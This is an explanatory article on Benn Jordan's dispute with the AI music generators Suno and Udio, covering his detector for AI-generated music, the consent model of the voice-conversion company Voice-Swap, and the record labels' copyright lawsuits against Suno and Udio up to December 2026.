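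Jordan had also trained an AI model to detect AI-generated music. Streaming services compress audio files by discarding sound that people can hardly hear, which leaves slight traces in the file. Jordan suspected that a generator trained on compressed music would reproduce those traces, so the detector looked for them. According to Music 3.0, it had so far identified Suno's songs 100% of the time. Jordan kept the details secret so that AI companies couldn't evade the detector.

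That figure may not hold up outside Jordan's own tests. *AI-generated music detection in broadcast monitoring* (2026) summarises earlier research in which simple detectors did very well under controlled conditions but often failed on unfamiliar generators or after simple changes to the audio. The paper also offers a different explanation for their success: they pick up flaws left by the decoder, the part of a generator that produces the final sound. If Jordan's detector was doing that, it could still catch Suno songs, but it wouldn't reveal anything about the training data. Even genuine traces of compression would only show that Suno had trained on compressed files, which a company can also get with permission.

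Jordan presented Poisonify, the tool for disrupting AI training, in an April 2025 video and discussed it again on the kill switch podcast that July. In the video, Jordan also tried Suno's feature for extending an uploaded song, said that it "doesn't sound very good" and, according to The FAIK Files, walked off camera to throw up.

### What happened when Jordan typed in a name

Jordan gave a more personal reason for the criticism in an interview with Alex Goldman, host of the podcast Hyperfixed. Twenty Thousand Hertz's *The Poop Song Conspiracy* rebroadcast the interview in May 2026, but Goldman probably recorded it in the second half of 2025, because he said an AI band from that summer had gone viral "earlier this year".

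Goldman wanted to know whether four silly songs about someone called Ethan were AI-generated. Jordan's detector flagged one as Suno's work, and it was the one Goldman had liked best. (The programme didn't report asking its uploader, so this wasn't much of a test.)

Jordan told Goldman that having music in the general training pool wasn't the main problem. Jordan didn't care if someone asked for a similar style and "some of my stuff is in there". But when Jordan typed "Benn Jordan" into Udio, the result was "really crappy music" that seemed inspired by Jordan's own. Udio was selling this as a service while Jordan's streaming royalties fell every year, and people were putting generated songs on the same streaming services to compete with Jordan. Fed up, Jordan stopped releasing music for a while.

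This is narrower than Jordan's statement to Marketplace in November 2025 that artists should get paid when companies train on their music. Perhaps Jordan was speaking personally in the first interview and for musicians in general in the second. Someone can also tolerate a practice in their own case and still think the company should pay for it. But the two statements lead to different remedies. Blocking artists' names would deal with much of what upset Jordan about Udio, while meeting the complaint to Marketplace would require paying artists even if no user ever typed a name.

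Jordan also told Marketplace that AI music wasn't much competition in quality. Musicians can still lose money to it if people play it, because streaming services generally divide a pool of money by share of streams. In an invented example, a service pays out £1 million for a billion streams, and a musician with a million of them gets £1,000. If generated songs add another 100 million streams without bringing in any new subscribers, the same musician gets £909.

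The Udio story is Jordan's account of a single experiment. Jordan didn't describe trying a plain request such as "glitchy electronic music" for comparison, and musicians may readily hear themselves in similar music. A fair test would mix songs made from the name with songs made from a description of the style, and ask listeners who know the Flashbulb to tell them apart. Still, Jordan knows the Flashbulb's music better than anyone, and Udio evidently accepted a request that used the name.

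### Did Voice-Swap shape the criticism?

Jordan joined Voice-Swap in September 2023 and Udio opened to the public in April 2024, so the Udio episode can't be what drew Jordan to consent-based AI. Working with a company that paid its singers may instead have made unpaid training look worse to Jordan, but the order of events doesn't establish this and Jordan doesn't seem to have said so. The reasons Jordan gave for the criticism were the imitations, the falling royalties and what the AI industry had got away with. Jordan had already fought Apple over unpaid album sales in 2008 and might well have objected to Suno and Udio without ever working for Voice-Swap.

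There is better evidence that Voice-Swap affected how Jordan argues. The claim that careful recordings cost less than endless retraining probably comes from the April 2025 video, so by then Jordan was apparently citing the company's experience as evidence against the generators. Mason Amadeus of The FAIK Files also brought up Voice-Swap when discussing that video, to show that Jordan wasn't simply an "AI hater". Amadeus's inference seems right, since Jordan had helped promote one AI product and trained another to detect Suno songs.

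The position at Voice-Swap also gave Jordan an interest in the success of licensed AI companies. This conflict of interest was probably small in 2025, because a service that changes the voice on an existing vocal hardly competes with one that makes whole songs.

### The same product with and without permission

People who typed a musician's name into Udio and people who chose a singer from Voice-Swap's menu both wanted something that sounded like a particular person. Voice-Swap had asked its singers for permission first, but Jordan learned of Udio's imitations only by testing it.

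Udio could have paid Jordan more easily than most musicians, because a user who types "Benn Jordan" tells the company whom to pay. Without a name in the prompt, Udio would have to trace the generated song back to its training data. Its chief executive, Andrew Sanchez, doubts that anyone can do this accurately, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Udio CEO Andrew Sanchez on ‘walled gardens’ in AI music*. When a user typed Jordan's name, Udio could have refused the request or offered him a share of the revenue, as Voice-Swap does for its singers. The behaviour that bothered Jordan most is thus the easiest to fix with Voice-Swap's method.

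In May 2026, Udio was building a version similar to Voice-Swap, in which users can make songs in the style of artists who have opted in but can't export them from the platform. The export ban goes further than Voice-Swap's rules, because it would keep the imitations off the streaming services where Jordan has to compete with them.

Voice-Swap can still compete with the singers whose voices it models. A producer who converts a vocal into Julia Nem's voice may not hire Julia Nem, and her share of the revenue may not make up for the lost work. But users still need a vocal performance to convert, so the service can't fill Spotify with songs as quickly as Suno can.

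### Suno's voice feature

In March 2026 Suno added a feature called Voices, which brought it closer to what Voice-Swap offers. Subscribers record or upload their own singing, and Suno uses that voice in the songs it generates. Voices are private by default. Music Business Worldwide's *Suno launches v5.5 AI model with voice capture and personalization features* reported that Suno checks that the voice belongs to the user by asking them to speak a random phrase and comparing it with the singing. This check looks stronger than relying on a user's promise, as Voice-Swap does for its newer speaking voices, though it would need independent testing against good voice clones.

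In *Suno v5.5*, Mikey Shulman (2026), Suno's co-founder and chief executive, presented the Voices feature as a way for people to show their musical identity. Unlike Voice-Swap, Voices doesn't offer professional singers' voices, so there is no singer to pay. Users consent to the copying of their own voices, but the underlying v5.5 model came before Suno's licensed models and was trained on data from musicians who hadn't known about it or consented.

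The same release let users train a personalised model on at least six tracks "from your catalog", as Suno's *Introducing v5.5* (2026) put it. Unless Suno checks who owns the tracks, someone could upload six by the Flashbulb and get much the same result Jordan got from Udio, without typing Jordan's name.

### Suno's defence

Shulman argues that Suno lets more people make music. The MBJ's *Generative AI in the Music Industry* (2025) reports that he thinks the world has too many listeners for each music maker and hopes to turn consumers into creators. In MusicRadar's *We’re the Ozempic of the music industry*, he compared Suno to earlier technologies that helped new artists and genres emerge.

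This is partly right, since someone who can't sing or play an instrument gets far more from Suno than from Voice-Swap. But Shulman put the case badly on the podcast 20VC, in an interview that the music-technology site CDM quoted in its article on Jordan's April 2025 video. "It's not really enjoyable to make music now," he said, because it takes so much time and practice. For many musicians, the practice is much of the pleasure. Shulman later told Billboard that he wished he had chosen different words.

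He also said in the 20VC interview that training on copyrighted music was "stock standard" and that every AI company did it. AI Musicpreneur, a site about AI and music, counted three contentious claims in the interview and only one retraction, and the regret he expressed doesn't seem to cover training. His claim about every AI company is too broad, because Fairly Trained has certified several music companies, including Voice-Swap, for using licensed data. Wider access to music-making doesn't require free training data either, since Suno's licensed models serve the same kind of user.

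Suno's legal defence is fair use, an American rule that permits some copying without the owner's consent. Courts consider the purpose of the copying, the nature of the original, the amount copied and the effect on the original's market. In 2024 Suno argued that its model listens to music and learns from it much as a young songwriter does. According to MusicRadar's *It's awful, it's illegal, and it's bad for our society*, Shulman added that the model produces new songs instead of repeating old ones, and that Suno blocks requests naming specific artists for this reason. The same article noted that Ed Newton-Rex, who runs Fairly Trained, had easily got near-copies of famous songs out of Suno.

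Suno's chief product officer, Jack Brody, said in September 2026 that the block on known artists was still in place (Axios' *Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG* (2026)). If the block works, Suno avoids the most obvious form of what Jordan experienced with Udio. Although Jordan is a persistent critic, his indifference to the general pool is closer to Suno's argument about learning than one might expect. They clearly disagree about competition, since a young songwriter can't turn out thousands of songs a day.

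### The lawsuits as of December 2026

The three major record companies sued Suno and Udio in June 2024, seeking up to $150,000 for each infringed work. Warner settled with both in November 2025, and Universal has settled with Udio but not Suno. Sony is still suing both. Law360's *Sony Lobs Another Copyright Suit Against AI Music Generator* reports a second Sony case in New York over thousands more recordings. The defendant is almost certainly Udio, because Sony's first case against Udio is also in New York.

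Universal and Sony filed a second suit against Suno on 18 September 2026, after the judge told them to bring their additional recordings in a separate case, according to PayAuthors' *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno* (2026). The first case covers 560 recordings and the second 60,202. At $150,000 per recording, the maximum damages would rise from $84 million to about $9 billion, though courts often award much less. The labels also allege that Suno found an indirect way to train its new v6 models on unlicensed music, Campbell reported in *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright* (2026).

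In its October reply, Suno admitted that it had built its models from millions of recordings and had downloaded training audio from YouTube with a tool called YT-DLP, according to PayAuthors' *Suno's answer to the labels' second suit* (2026). YouTube's audio is compressed, so Jordan was right that Suno had trained on compressed music, though this doesn't show what his detector was picking up. Suno denies that any of this was unlawful. It argues that it did the copying out of public view to make a new product, and accuses the labels of misusing copyright to extend a monopoly over music.

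The court may not rule on fair use for some time. Suno has asked it to pause the second case until the court decides fair use in the first, where the deadline for the main motions is now 22 June 2027 (PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026)). The labels also claim that Suno bypassed a technical lock on YouTube's audio, which is a separate offence under American law. They could conceivably win on that claim even if the training was fair use.

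Part of the labels' case is that generated music dilutes the market for human recordings, which is roughly what Jordan said about falling royalties. Imitation of a musician's style is harder to challenge through copyright, because American law generally lets people imitate the sound of a recording if they don't copy the recording itself. Axios reported that the country singer Jason Isbell and others had brought a class action over artists' identities, which seems closer to what happened to Jordan.

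Other courts have recently ruled against AI companies. In September an American appeals court rejected a fair-use defence from a company that had copied Thomson Reuters' legal material to train an AI system (Music Business Worldwide's *US appeals court rejects ‘fair use’ defense over AI training* (2026)). That decision doesn't bind the Massachusetts court hearing Suno's case, and it didn't involve music. Over the summer Suno lost a case in Munich to GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, and Suno may appeal (Schwarzkopp's *Universal Music und Sony Music klagen auch gegen neues Suno-Modell* (2026)). In October the music publisher Reservoir sued Suno over songs by Joni Mitchell, Johnny Cash and Madonna (Music Business Worldwide's *Suno and Anthropic sued by Reservoir* (2026)).

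### Whose consent do the licences provide?

Suno developed its v6 models with Warner, BMG and Believe, which is an improvement on downloading music from YouTube, at least if the labels' new allegation is wrong. But a label may give permission when the musician hasn't, whereas the singers on Voice-Swap's roster agree for themselves.

Brody said the partnership would bring in money for Suno's partners from launch day, and that later products would let people remix music from participating artists, who would earn from it (Engadget's *Suno trained its v6 AI music models*). The Next Web's *Suno launches AI music models trained on licensed Warner and BMG catalogue* said artists would get paid when "a product that does not exist yet arrives".

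Warner's agreement promises artists and songwriters control over whether new AI music uses their names, images, likenesses, voices and compositions, according to MusicRadar's *Artists and songwriters will have full control*. This promise covers the imitation Jordan objected to, but it doesn't mention sound recordings, which labels usually own. Warner may therefore be able to license a singer's albums for training even if the singer refuses to let users imitate them.

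Believe's terms come closer to requiring each artist's consent. Believe distributes music for many independent artists, partly through its subsidiary TuneCore, and the v6 models include music only from participating artists and labels. Music Week's *Suno rolls out new generation of AI music models* reported that artists who consent to take part will get paid. But a label could presumably still opt in on behalf of its artists.

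Even where the licences bring in money, it may not reach the performers. In June 2026 the American Federation of Musicians, a union, sued Warner and Universal over money from their AI settlements, according to Tech Times' *Musicians Sue Warner and Universal Over AI Settlement Money* (2026).

Jordan bought back the rights to recordings from labels years ago, so no major label can consent to the use of those recordings on Jordan's behalf or keep a settlement for them. But Jordan also doesn't automatically benefit from the labels' deals, which don't seem to compensate independent musicians for the training of Suno's earlier models. Independent artists have filed a separate lawsuit, which well-known copyright lawyers joined in June 2026. *Suno Offers Cash As Formidable Lawyer Joins Artists' Lawsuit* (Houghton, 2026) reports that Suno began offering independent artists cash grants that same week.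 These grants don't pay musicians for recordings that Suno has already used.
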